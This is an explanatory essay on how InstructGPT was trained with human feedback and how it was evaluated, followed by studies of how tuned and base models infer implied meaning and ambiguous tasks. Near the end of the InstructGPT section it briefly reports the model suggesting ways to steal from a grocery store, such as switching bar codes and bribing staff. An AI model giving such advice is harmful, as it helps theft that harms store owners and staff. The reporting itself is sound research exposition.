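FLAN and T0 were trained on datasets in which each item had a right answer, but most requests to an assistant don't have one. Nobody can list the correct answers to a request for a story about a frog, but someone who reads two such stories can usually say which is better. OpenAI used judgments of this kind to train InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI further trained GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters in three stages.

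### Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI then let customers try an early SFT model in its Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. Their inputs became the main source of prompts for the other two stages.

| Stage | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
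|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT prompt count overstates the variety of the first stage's training data, because the researchers built several prompts from a single instruction by changing its worked examples. The responses were also short, averaging 38 tokens for labeler-written prompts.

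The researchers trained the model on these responses for 16 passes. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting responses it had not seen, which is normally a reason to stop. But people's ratings of its outputs kept improving, so writing a response that people like is evidently a different goal from predicting one labeler's exact words.

The second stage trained a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a score r(x, y). Labelers ranked between K = 4 and K = 9 outputs for each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. With y_w as the preferred output in a pair and y_l as the other, the loss is

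$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a labeler prefers the first output. If the first output scores one point higher, the chance is 73%.

For the parent's request for a bedtime story about a frog, a labeler might rank the sleeping-frog story first, the heron story second, and a list of further story requests last. The table shows the loss for two reward models with invented scores. Model 1 gives the three outputs 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5. Model 2 swaps the scores of the two stories.

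| Pair, preferred output first | Loss, model 1 | Loss, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping frog, heron | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Sleeping frog, list | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Heron, list | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Both models have learned to rank a story above a list. Nearly all of the second model's extra loss comes from the pair in which both outputs are stories, so training pushes it to rank the story the parent would want higher. A ranking can therefore train a model to distinguish a literal reading from an intended one, if the labeler notices the difference.

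In the third stage, the model wrote responses to customers' prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model to earn higher scores. Write π for the model in training and π^SFT for the model it started from. Training maximized

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

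The term with β penalizes the model for moving away from the SFT model. The logarithm, averaged over the model's outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Without this penalty, the model could start producing strange text that the reward model overrates. The researchers set β to 0.02. If training makes each token of a 100-token response 65% more probable, the logarithm is about 50 and the penalty is about one point. People's ratings were best with β at about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at 0 and 2.

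The term with γ, which the researchers set to 27.8, rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, to preserve abilities that the other training might damage. InstructGPT refers to the models trained with this term. They also trained versions without it, which they call PPO models.

If γ is zero, the distribution that maximizes the objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

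Reinforcement learning therefore reweights responses that the SFT model could already produce. Suppose the SFT model writes the heron story ten times as often as the sleeping-frog story, and the reward model scores the sleeping-frog story 0.1 higher. Dividing 0.1 by the KL penalty coefficient, 0.02, gives 5, so the sleeping-frog story becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as frequent relative to the heron story. The ideal model would then write it about fifteen times as often as the heron story. Real training stops well before this point. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 responses, about eight per prompt.

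### What the labelers rewarded

The labelers had to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted. Their instructions for the final evaluations counted answering the question that users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it" as helpful. A response should not assume that "football" means American football, and it should ask for clarification if an instruction is too confusing. It should not invent an excuse for missing a meeting when drafting a reply to an email, but it can make up context for an email to Socrates.

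Continuing the text could also be the right response. If a prompt was "There once was a wise frog named Julius", labelers were to assume that the user wanted the rest of the story. Prompts in this style made up 17.9% of the SFT training data and 15.5% of the reward model's. InstructGPT's training therefore included examples of when to continue a text as well as when to answer it.

### The small model's win

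The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data. They measured each model's win rate, which is how often labelers preferred its output to that of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They chose this baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT had a higher win rate than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 135 times larger.

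This comparison is indirect, so it could in principle rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose the common opponent always writes responses worth 5 out of 10. A small model scores 6 on 40% of prompts and 1 on the rest, while a large model scores 9 on 25% and 4 on the rest. The small model beats the opponent more often, 40% to 25%, but the large model would win at least 60% of direct comparisons between the two.

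The paper's figures allow a rough check on the method of comparing models through a common opponent. The largest InstructGPT beat the common opponent in 73.4% of comparisons, and a version of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data beat it in 29.8%. If a single scale of quality explained every preference, these rates would imply that InstructGPT beats the FLAN version 87% of the time. When labelers compared the two directly, they preferred InstructGPT 78 ± 4% of the time. The indirect method therefore ranked the two models correctly but exaggerated the gap. Labelers also rated each output from 1 to 7 without reference to an opponent, and those ratings largely matched the win rates. The small model's win over GPT-3 is probably real, but the margin is uncertain.

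The win rates mentioned earlier, 85 ± 3% over plain GPT-3 and 71 ± 4% over GPT-3 with OpenAI's best few-shot prefix, come from direct comparisons between the 175-billion-parameter models. (The margins are 95% confidence intervals.)

The drop from 85% to 71% suggests how much of the preference came from GPT-3's failure to respond. Let c be the share of prompts that GPT-3 continues when it should answer, and q the share of comparisons that InstructGPT wins when both models answer. If labelers always prefer an answer to an unwanted continuation, InstructGPT's win rate is

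$$c + (1-c)\,q$$

Suppose also that the prefix makes GPT-3 answer every time and changes nothing else. Then q is 0.71, and a win rate of 0.85 implies that c is about 0.48, so GPT-3 would have continued nearly half of the prompts instead of answering them. Both assumptions are crude, but the formula shows how a small model can win without writing better answers. With c at 0.48, if labelers preferred the small model's answer only 20% of the time when both models answered, it would still win 58% of all comparisons.

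Labelers also recorded specific faults. InstructGPT was less likely than GPT-3 to attempt the wrong task and more likely to obey explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. On tasks that should use only a supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The extra training took much less compute than pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, and training the SFT model took 4.9. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) These figures exclude experimental runs and the labelers' time. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, work on alignment was a better investment than a larger model.

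### GPT-3 tuned on FLAN and T0 data

To compare kinds of tuning data, the researchers also tuned one copy of 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN collection and another on the data behind T0++, using about a million examples for each. Both models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78 ± 4% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79 ± 4%.

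*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* offers two explanations. First, public datasets favor tasks that software can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, public datasets lack a wide enough variety of inputs, at least of the kind real users would send.

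These head-to-head results reflect both InstructGPT's different data and its use of reinforcement learning. The win rates against the SFT model better isolate the effect of the data, because the SFT, FLAN and T0 models all learned by imitating example responses. The FLAN version won 29.8% of those comparisons and the T0 version 26.8%. Training on about 13,000 prompts with responses from labelers therefore improved responses to customers' requests more than training on a million examples from public datasets.

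More training on the same public data would probably not have closed the gap. The reward model's scores for the FLAN model leveled off after about 400,000 examples, and the researchers chose the checkpoint of each model that scored best. But the SFT model had an advantage in this comparison, since labelers from the same team wrote its training responses and judged the results. The order may well be different on RTE, where InstructGPT scored 66.8% without examples in its prompt, well below the original T0's median of 81.2% under different prompts.

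### Whose prompts and whose judgment

Most of the test prompts came from users of an early InstructGPT model and were written for a model that follows instructions, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. These prompts often ended where an answer would naturally come next. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

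This check also shows that unwanted continuation cannot fully explain the preference. On a prompt that ends in "A:", continuing the text means answering the question, yet labelers still preferred InstructGPT overall. Its answers may have been better, and GPT-3 may also have lost some comparisons because it kept writing after a good answer, as base models tend to do.

The labelers were a small group, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. To find out whether InstructGPT had merely learned their tastes, the researchers hired a second group who had produced no training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The researchers also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the labelers and used them to predict the choices of the rest. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers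 whose data they were trained on. Labelers in the first group agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler's choice would.

None of these checks involved the customers. Labelers saw only the text of a prompt, not who sent it or where the output would appear. An output that matched a labeler's wrong guess about what the customer wanted therefore counted as a success. Labelers also skipped prompts when the task was very unclear, yet they still marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. The results are therefore least informative about the requests where intent is hardest to read.

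### Preference is not ability

People may prefer one output to another for its tone, length or format, or just because it answers at all. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which none of these count. Models were given sentences containing up to ten insults and asked to remove one to three particular words. An output was correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly. The table shows the percentage correct, with standard errors. The sizes of the smaller models are estimates because OpenAI had not disclosed them.

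| Parameters | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 1.6 ± 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7 ± 0.8 | 5.4 ± 0.6 |
| 175 billion | 38.5 ± 1.3 | 35.6 ± 1.3 |

The untuned model with 175 billion parameters was right fifteen times as often as the tuned model with about 1.3 billion, the size of the InstructGPT model that beat GPT-3 in OpenAI's evaluation. Tuning had little effect on accuracy at any size, while increasing the model's size raised it greatly.

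The wording of the prompt helps explain why GPT-3 did so well without tuning. The prompt gave the insulting sentence, stated that "the ideal text" should remove a certain word but otherwise be unchanged, and then supplied the first words of the corrected sentence, so the most natural continuation was the rest of that sentence. The experiment tests whether a model can make the edit once it's clear that an edit should come next, but provides little evidence about whether it would follow a plain instruction to do so.

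Exact matching is also a harsh test. In the example that Scheurer and colleagues print, the target also omits an unrelated comma from the original sentence, so a model that kept the comma would fail even if it removed the right word. A more important limitation is that the tuned models were not the reinforcement-learning models that won the preference tests. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, a later paper by Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), reports nearly the same results and identifies the tuned models as OpenAI's "FeedME" series, which were instruction-tuned models sold through its API. The table is good evidence that tuning a small model does not give it a large model's precision, but it is not a direct test of the small InstructGPT.

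The 2022 paper also includes a human-judged task, in which Scheurer and colleagues had the largest models summarize 100 Reddit posts and compared the results with summaries by the posts' authors. GPT-3 won 19.0% of these comparisons and the tuned model won 35.0%. Tuning nearly doubled the win rate, although it did not improve word removal at this model size. One of the researchers did all the judging, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

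### The alignment tax

OpenAI's own benchmark results include the small InstructGPT and show a similar gap in ability. Tuning also lowered some of the large model's scores, an effect the researchers call an alignment tax. These are the scores without worked examples. F1 measures the word overlap between an output and a reference answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | PPO, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion |
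|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 78.1 | 55.2 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2, questions about a text (F1) | 64.3 | 45.5 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 14.7 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 25.8 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 56.3 | 53.8 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

The small model that labelers preferred to GPT-3 scored below GPT-3 on all five tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, human evaluators rated it slightly less truthful and informative than an untuned GPT-3 model of the same size. The larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 on these questions.

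In the PPO column, where reinforcement learning used no pretraining text, the model scored about a third lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and more than a third lower on translation. Adding the pretraining term recovered most of this loss without much effect on labelers' preferences. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not fully restore the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores, even with β at 100 times its normal value, and it sharply reduced the reward.

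DROP looks like an exception, since InstructGPT's score is still little more than half of GPT-3's. But when the prompt included worked examples, InstructGPT scored 33.3 and GPT-3 35.3, so InstructGPT had not lost the ability in training. One likely cause of its lower score without examples is the length of its answers. A DROP question about which age group was second largest has the reference answer "25 to 44". A twelve-word sentence containing those three words is correct and perhaps friendlier, but its F1 is only about 40. Worked examples show the model that the answer should be short.

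Length cannot explain the whole alignment tax. With worked examples in the prompt, the PPO model scored 52.0 on SQuADv2, while GPT-3 scored 69.8 and InstructGPT scored 69.9. Reinforcement learning alone had therefore either damaged some of the model's ability or made it too hard to recover with a few examples, and the pretraining text mixed into InstructGPT's training prevented this.

### Errors that remained

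InstructGPT sometimes answered questions with false premises instead of correcting them. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and that others see socks as fuel after a demanding activity. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported these theories, but did not point out that people do not eat socks. GPT-3's answer read like a spoof, with questions and answers about the flavor of the awakened mind. InstructGPT's output looks more like a sincere reply, which could make it more misleading.

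Here the model accepted a premise that is false on any reading of the question, whereas the error in the frog example would be to respond to the wrong reading of a request. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few prompts with false premises. The labelers' instructions for the final evaluations did cover such prompts. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should reject the premise instead of calling the reason unclear. During training, however, labelers had prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness.

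InstructGPT also hedged too much, probably because of the rewards used to train it. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the density of the ball, before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. OpenAI had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the researchers think the reward model learned to favor hedging in general.

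Performance also fell when an instruction contained several constraints, as in the paper's example of a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. The model also struggled with limits on the number of sentences in a summary. These requests are clear, so the failure may lie in carrying them out.

Some InstructGPT outputs still partly continued the prompt. One labeler's prompt asked for a shopping list and then gave a recipe for stuffed zucchini that ended just before the baking step. GPT-3 wrote the missing step. InstructGPT wrote "Bake, uncovered, at 350° for 20-25 minutes" and then the shopping list, with quantities the recipe had not given, such as a pound of beef. In the mixture view, tuning had put most of the weight on a response but left some on the rest of the recipe, and both appeared in one output.

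Following the user's intent also meant helping users who wanted to do harm. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 listed similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. The researchers let the model comply with such requests and left it to later work to determine when it should refuse.

### Tuning practice by 2026

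In January 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API. The three-stage process used to train them became standard around the time of ChatGPT, but developers have since added many more stages. Lambert now describes RLHF as one component of post-training, used mainly to shape style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

The training data has grown and changed. Tülu 3, published with its full recipe in 2024, used about a million instruction examples, most of them written by other models, and about a million preference pairs. Its last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks whether an answer is correct, for instance in mathematics. This kind of training was a central stage for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though the end of its training still used reward models for general requests.

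Several newer recipes train a separate specialist model for each area, such as coding, then combine them. The final model writes its own outputs and learns from the specialists' predictions on them, a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 learned from nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten. The developers of leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude have not published their full methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of those models' behavior comes from human preferences.

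## Tests of implied meaning and ambiguous tasks

OpenAI's labelers judged InstructGPT by their own guesses about what customers wanted. Two experiments from 2022 tested more directly how well models infer intent, using items whose intended answer the researchers already knew. In one, models had to work out what a speaker had implied. In the other, they were given an instruction or a few examples that could fit either of two tasks.

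### An indirect answer

Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" He replies, "I have to work." He doesn't mention the party, but Esther understands that he isn't coming. This is an implicature, a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it. The philosopher Paul Grice explained implicatures by assuming that speakers cooperate. Juan's reply seems irrelevant, but Esther assumes he means it to be relevant. Since he can't be at work and at the party at the same time, she infers that he isn't coming. Juan can cancel the implicature without contradicting himself by adding "but I'll come afterwards".

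The example comes from Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, who tested models on 600 exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. For each exchange they made two texts that differ in one word. Both report Esther's question and Juan's reply, but one ends "which means no" and the other "which means yes". The model passes if

$$p_\theta(\text{text ending in "no"}) > p_\theta(\text{text ending in "yes"})$$

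This is the rank classification used to test T0, so a low score cannot come from the model writing more questions instead of an answer. In three of the six prompt templates, the answer is also the natural next word of a sentence.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the templates, for some of the models. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Tuning | No examples | 1 example | 5 examples |
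|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | None | 57.7 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| OPT, 13 billion | None | 61.0 | 60.6 | 67.4 |
| Cohere, 52 billion | None | 58.5 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
| T0, 11 billion | Benchmark datasets | 55.6 | 47.8 | 47.0 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | Benchmark datasets | 60.8 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | Individual instructions | 72.3 | 72.7 | 74.5 |
| Cohere-command, 52 billion | Individual instructions | 60.2 | 72.8 | 75.4 |
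| GPT-4 | Individual instructions | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.0 |

People averaged 86.2%. They fell short of 100% partly because some labels were wrong. On 30 of the items, at most one of five people agreed with the label, and the researchers judged 18 of those labels to be mistakes. One mistaken label was "no" for the reply "I'm drowning in work" to the question "Are you busy?"

Models tuned on benchmark datasets did no better than base models. Ruis and colleagues attribute the success of OpenAI's and Cohere's tuned models to training data in which each example has its own instruction, whereas data such as T0's use the same instructions for a whole dataset. But OpenAI had not published its exact method, and the models also differ in size. Cohere's tuned model, with 6 billion parameters, scored 66.3% without examples, while the best Flan-T5 model, with 780 million, scored 63.3%. This gap is about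 as large as the usual variation between templates, so the kind of tuning may matter less than it appears from the table.

Tuned models improved with size more consistently than base models did. Without examples, GPT-3 stayed between 51% and 58% at all four sizes, while OpenAI's tuned series rose from 56.5% to 72.3%. Both improved with size when given five examples. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the tuned models, so this table pairs them with GPT-3 models by rank.

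| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 5 examples | 55.7 | 62.6 | 62.4 | 68.7 |
| Tuned series, 5 examples | 57.6 | 66.1 | 71.3 | 74.5 |

The smallest tuned model led its counterpart by only two points, so tuning added little where the model was small.

### How much of the gap is format

A model can fail this test without misunderstanding anyone if it leans toward one of the two answers. Suppose that a model's preference for "no" over "yes" has two parts:

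$$\log \frac{p(\text{"no"} \mid x)}{p(\text{"yes"} \mid x)} = e(x) + b$$

Here e(x) is the evidence the model draws from the exchange x, and b is a constant bias toward one of the words. If e(x) is +1 when the reply means no and −1 when it means yes, the model distinguishes the two kinds of reply perfectly. But if b is −2, it always answers "yes" and scores 50% on a balanced test. An example in the prompt might correct b just by showing what answers look like.

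To test whether worked examples helped in this way, Ruis and colleagues gave some models examples with random labels. These examples showed the layout and the permitted words but gave no reliable information about which replies mean yes.

| Model | No examples | 5 examples, random labels | 5 examples, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 57.7 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| text-davinci-001 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
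| Difference | 14.6 | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| Cohere, 52 billion | 58.5 | 60.5 | 65.1 |
| Cohere-command, 52 billion | 60.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 |
| Difference | 1.7 | 13.0 | 10.3 |

Scores without examples overstate the lead of OpenAI's tuned model and understate the ability of Cohere's. OpenAI's tuned model leads by almost 15 points without examples, but more than half of that lead disappears when both models get five correct examples. Examples with random labels raise the score of Cohere's tuned model by 13 points, although it seemed to have gained almost nothing from tuning when tested without examples. Random labels could not have taught it what people imply, so it must already have had most of the ability and lacked only the format.

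Tuned models still lead by 6 to 13 points when examples supply the format, which is the study's best evidence that tuning improved more than the tendency to answer. The true-label column is fairer to base models, which may imitate wrong labels as Codex imitated buggy functions. The Cohere pair is also the cleaner comparison because Cohere made the tuned model from the base model in the pair.

The results by item type make it less likely that the remaining lead comes from a better understanding of context. In 94 of the items, the implication depends on the situation, as when someone declines a nightcap with "I've gotta get up early." In another 47, the implication comes from a particular word and holds in almost any situation, as when "some" implies "not all." Without examples, GPT-3 scored 53% on the first type and 71% on the second, while text-davinci-001 scored 60% and 79%. People scored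 83% and 92%. If tuning had mainly taught the model to reason from context, it should have raised scores more on the context-dependent items, but the gain was about the same for both types. With so few items, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The accuracy of tuned models also depended on the form of the question. Ruis and colleagues retested text-davinci-002 on the same implicatures by putting both texts in one prompt and asking which was coherent. Its accuracy without examples fell from 71% to 59% when it answered with a letter, and to 49% when it answered with the full text.

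Written reasoning helped GPT-4, the strongest model. With five examples that spelled out the reasoning, its accuracy reached 86.5%, about the human average. In one exchange, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and gets the reply "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is one. GPT-4 had got this wrong under all six templates, but with reasoning it got it right under five. The same kind of prompt lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 68.7% to 60.3%.

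### Two tasks that fit the same examples

In everyday use, a person may leave out part of the task. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a test of such ambiguity. Each item asks for the letter X or Y, and two different rules could determine the letter.

One item begins with these labeled sentences:

| Sentence | Answer |
|---|---|
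| The hawk is in the canyon | X |
| The director is in the museum | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow | ? |

The answers so far fit two rules. X could mark sentences about animals, which would make the hiker sentence Y, or sentences with outdoor locations, which would make it X. An informative instruction resolves the ambiguity by telling the model to output X for an outdoor location. An uninformative one replaces the category with "[category withheld]", so nobody can do better than chance without a bias toward one of the rules.

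The researchers generated the sentences from templates, using three pairs of features: subject and location, religious leader and pronoun, and proper noun and negation. Each item is consistent with two rules, so the layout doesn't show which one the user intends. This avoids a problem with the misleading prompts given to T0, where the layout favored one task. A model that follows the format but not the intended rule will score 50%, well below a model that uses the instruction.

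Examples can settle the question too. In a second experiment, the instruction was always uninformative, and the model or person saw up to twenty sentences, with each correct answer revealed before the next sentence. The first answer leaves one possible rule for each feature. Since the two features vary independently, each further sentence has an even chance of separating the rules. The chance that both are still possible after n sentences is therefore

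$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

This is one in sixteen after five sentences and about one in 500,000 after twenty. An ideal learner would soon make no errors.

### Large and tuned

With informative instructions and two examples, people answered perfectly on five of the six features, though only 33 people took part. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two large models trained with human feedback data, came close. All the other models did relatively poorly, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a 178-billion-parameter base model from AI21, and OpenAI's smaller tuned models. Neither size nor tuning alone was enough for a model to do well, and tuning on benchmark datasets did not help T0++ either.

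The experiment with twenty sentences gave a mostly similar result. The best tuned model outperformed people, who did about as well as AI21's base model and the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. That GPT-3 model beat the 175-billion-parameter version, but tuning made the smaller model worse and the larger one much better. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best model's result superhuman, because the participants may have become tired or distracted. All the models and people did considerably worse than the ideal learner.

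Errors in answer format explain little of this. By the end of the twenty sentences, even the smallest models always produced X or Y. They had learned the answer format from the examples but were worse at learning which feature mattered. Format errors did lower scores in the test with an uninformative instruction and only two examples, where several base models sometimes produced other letters, such as Z, and scored below 50%.

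However, OpenAI's base and tuned models may have differed in size and pretraining as well as tuning. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 themselves. They used 272 prompts covering four of the six features and tested the model on the other two. Fine-tuning closed the gap with text-davinci-002 for all three ways of dividing the features. A control model trained on the same kind of prompts, but with only one feature varying in each, did not improve.

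Both versions had the same practice at answering X or Y, so this result is stronger evidence than the implicature results that training can improve inference as well as format. It also shows that the improvement can take little training. OpenAI's labelers wrote some instructions with worked examples, and if some of those instructions left the task ambiguous, OpenAI's tuned models may have had similar practice.

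The skill may still be narrow. The features in the test were new, but the structure was the same as in training, with two candidate rules and two letters. To succeed, a model has to find the feature that predicts the answers, but it hardly needs to consider the person who wrote them. A model trained this way might be no better at guessing that the parent of a four-year-old wants a calm story.

A more realistic test asked text-davinci-002 to write a command that creates a storage folder on Amazon's servers. The prompt's two examples were for people with Japanese names and put the folder in Japan. They left unclear whether a folder for someone named Margaret Richards, for instance, should also go there. The model sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes chose another, and it switched more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one more example with a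 name of the same origin almost eliminated the errors.

Models that performed the task well could not always describe it. When asked to name the withheld category after twenty examples, the two best models sometimes succeeded with religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other features.

### Base models after GPT-3

By 2025, base models scored well above chance on the implicature test. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on open base models without giving them examples.

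| Base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion (2022 result) | 57.7 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 63.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 67.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 69.5 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 71.7 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 70.5 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 75.5 |

The smallest model listed after GPT-3 in the table scored higher than GPT-3 with about one three-hundredth as many parameters. The largest OLMo 2 model also beat the 2022 scores of text-davinci-001 and ChatGPT, but not the scores of GPT-4 or people. This level of performance therefore does not require instruction tuning. Better pretraining is probably the cause, since developers trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. However, the test exchanges had been public since 2020, so some may have been in the training data.

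These results don't show whether the gap between base and tuned models has closed, because the table has no scores for tuned versions of the same models. A model that scores 75.5% is still 10.7 points below the human average of 86.2%.

### From one training stage to the next

Yu and colleagues wrote a test, ALTPRAG, to compare training stages. Each item has a question and two replies with nearly the same literal content but different effects. Asked "Are you going to the gym?", one colleague says yes and admits to having slacked off lately, while the other answers by asking whether they ever do anything else on a Friday. The model has to explain what each speaker intends and why someone might choose one reply over the other.

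The researchers tested base models and the same models after SFT and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4.1 judged which explanation better captured the speaker's intent. This table gives the win rate of the later stage in each pair.

| Model | SFT against base | DPO against SFT | DPO against base |
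|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 73.1% | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 43.2% | 92.3% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73.7% | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 61.3% | 90.4% | 89.0% |

DPO models won every comparison, while SFT results were less consistent. The largest OLMo 2 base model beat its SFT version, although the paper describes a steady improvement from base to SFT to DPO. On a separate ten-point scale, base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, while DPO models generally scored 8 or more.

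These gaps are much larger than the 6 to 13 points that remained on the yes-or-no test, probably because the tests measure different things. A model can correctly classify a reply as sarcastic and still explain it badly, just as the best models on AmbiBench followed rules they could not state. To reduce this problem, every model received the same prompt, which included examples of an assistant answering other questions. That prompt gets a base model to answer, but it does not necessarily make the model write well.

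The judging may also have favored the tuned models. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations, which three of the researchers checked, so a model that writes like an OpenAI assistant may have had an advantage. The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed fairly well with trained human annotators, which makes it less likely that its own quirks explain the result, but people can also prefer a polished explanation. All the post-training in these comparisons also came from one organization, the Allen Institute for AI.

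*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) distinguishes more clearly between continuing a text and misjudging the user's intent. It measures how often a model's advice misses the user's goal. The table shows the percentage of failures for OLMo 2 7B.

| Type of item | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 35.2 | 24.8 | 9.6 |
| Main trap items | 30.8 | 28.5 | 7.7 |
| A practical constraint combined with distress | 52.3 | 52.3 | 13.8 |

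SFT made no significant difference on the trap items, where a plausible answer can miss what the user needs. In the empathy condition, however, it cut failures from 91.4% to 31.4%. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* links that drop to the model learning to answer instead of continuing the text. So for this model, SFT mostly corrected the tendency to continue the text, and DPO taught it to respond to the goal. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) cites work by Wu and others that also found preference optimization more effective than SFT, in their case for training on pragmatic data.

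One result from a single 7-billion-parameter model cannot show that the training stages have distinct roles in general. DPO might also have taught the model a habit of giving practical advice, which would raise the score even if the model got no better at inferring what individual users want. A good control would include distressed users who want comfort and have no practical problem to solve.

### Knowing, answering and adapting to a speaker

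Tuning can also make a model base its answers on information it had already extracted from the text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes on six base models and their post-trained versions. Probes are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's internal activity. In every model, the probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, both with and without negation. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, but their post-trained versions did.

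The study did not test implicatures, but a base model might likewise infer that Juan isn't coming and still give "yes" a higher probability than "no". The fault could lie in e(x) as well as in b in the earlier equation, since the model may fail to use the relevant information or use it in the wrong direction. A higher score after tuning would then reflect better use of an inference the model could already make. However, when Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, their answers distinguished the two less well on average after post-training.

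*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking before answering makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" literally, so that "some" is compatible with "all".

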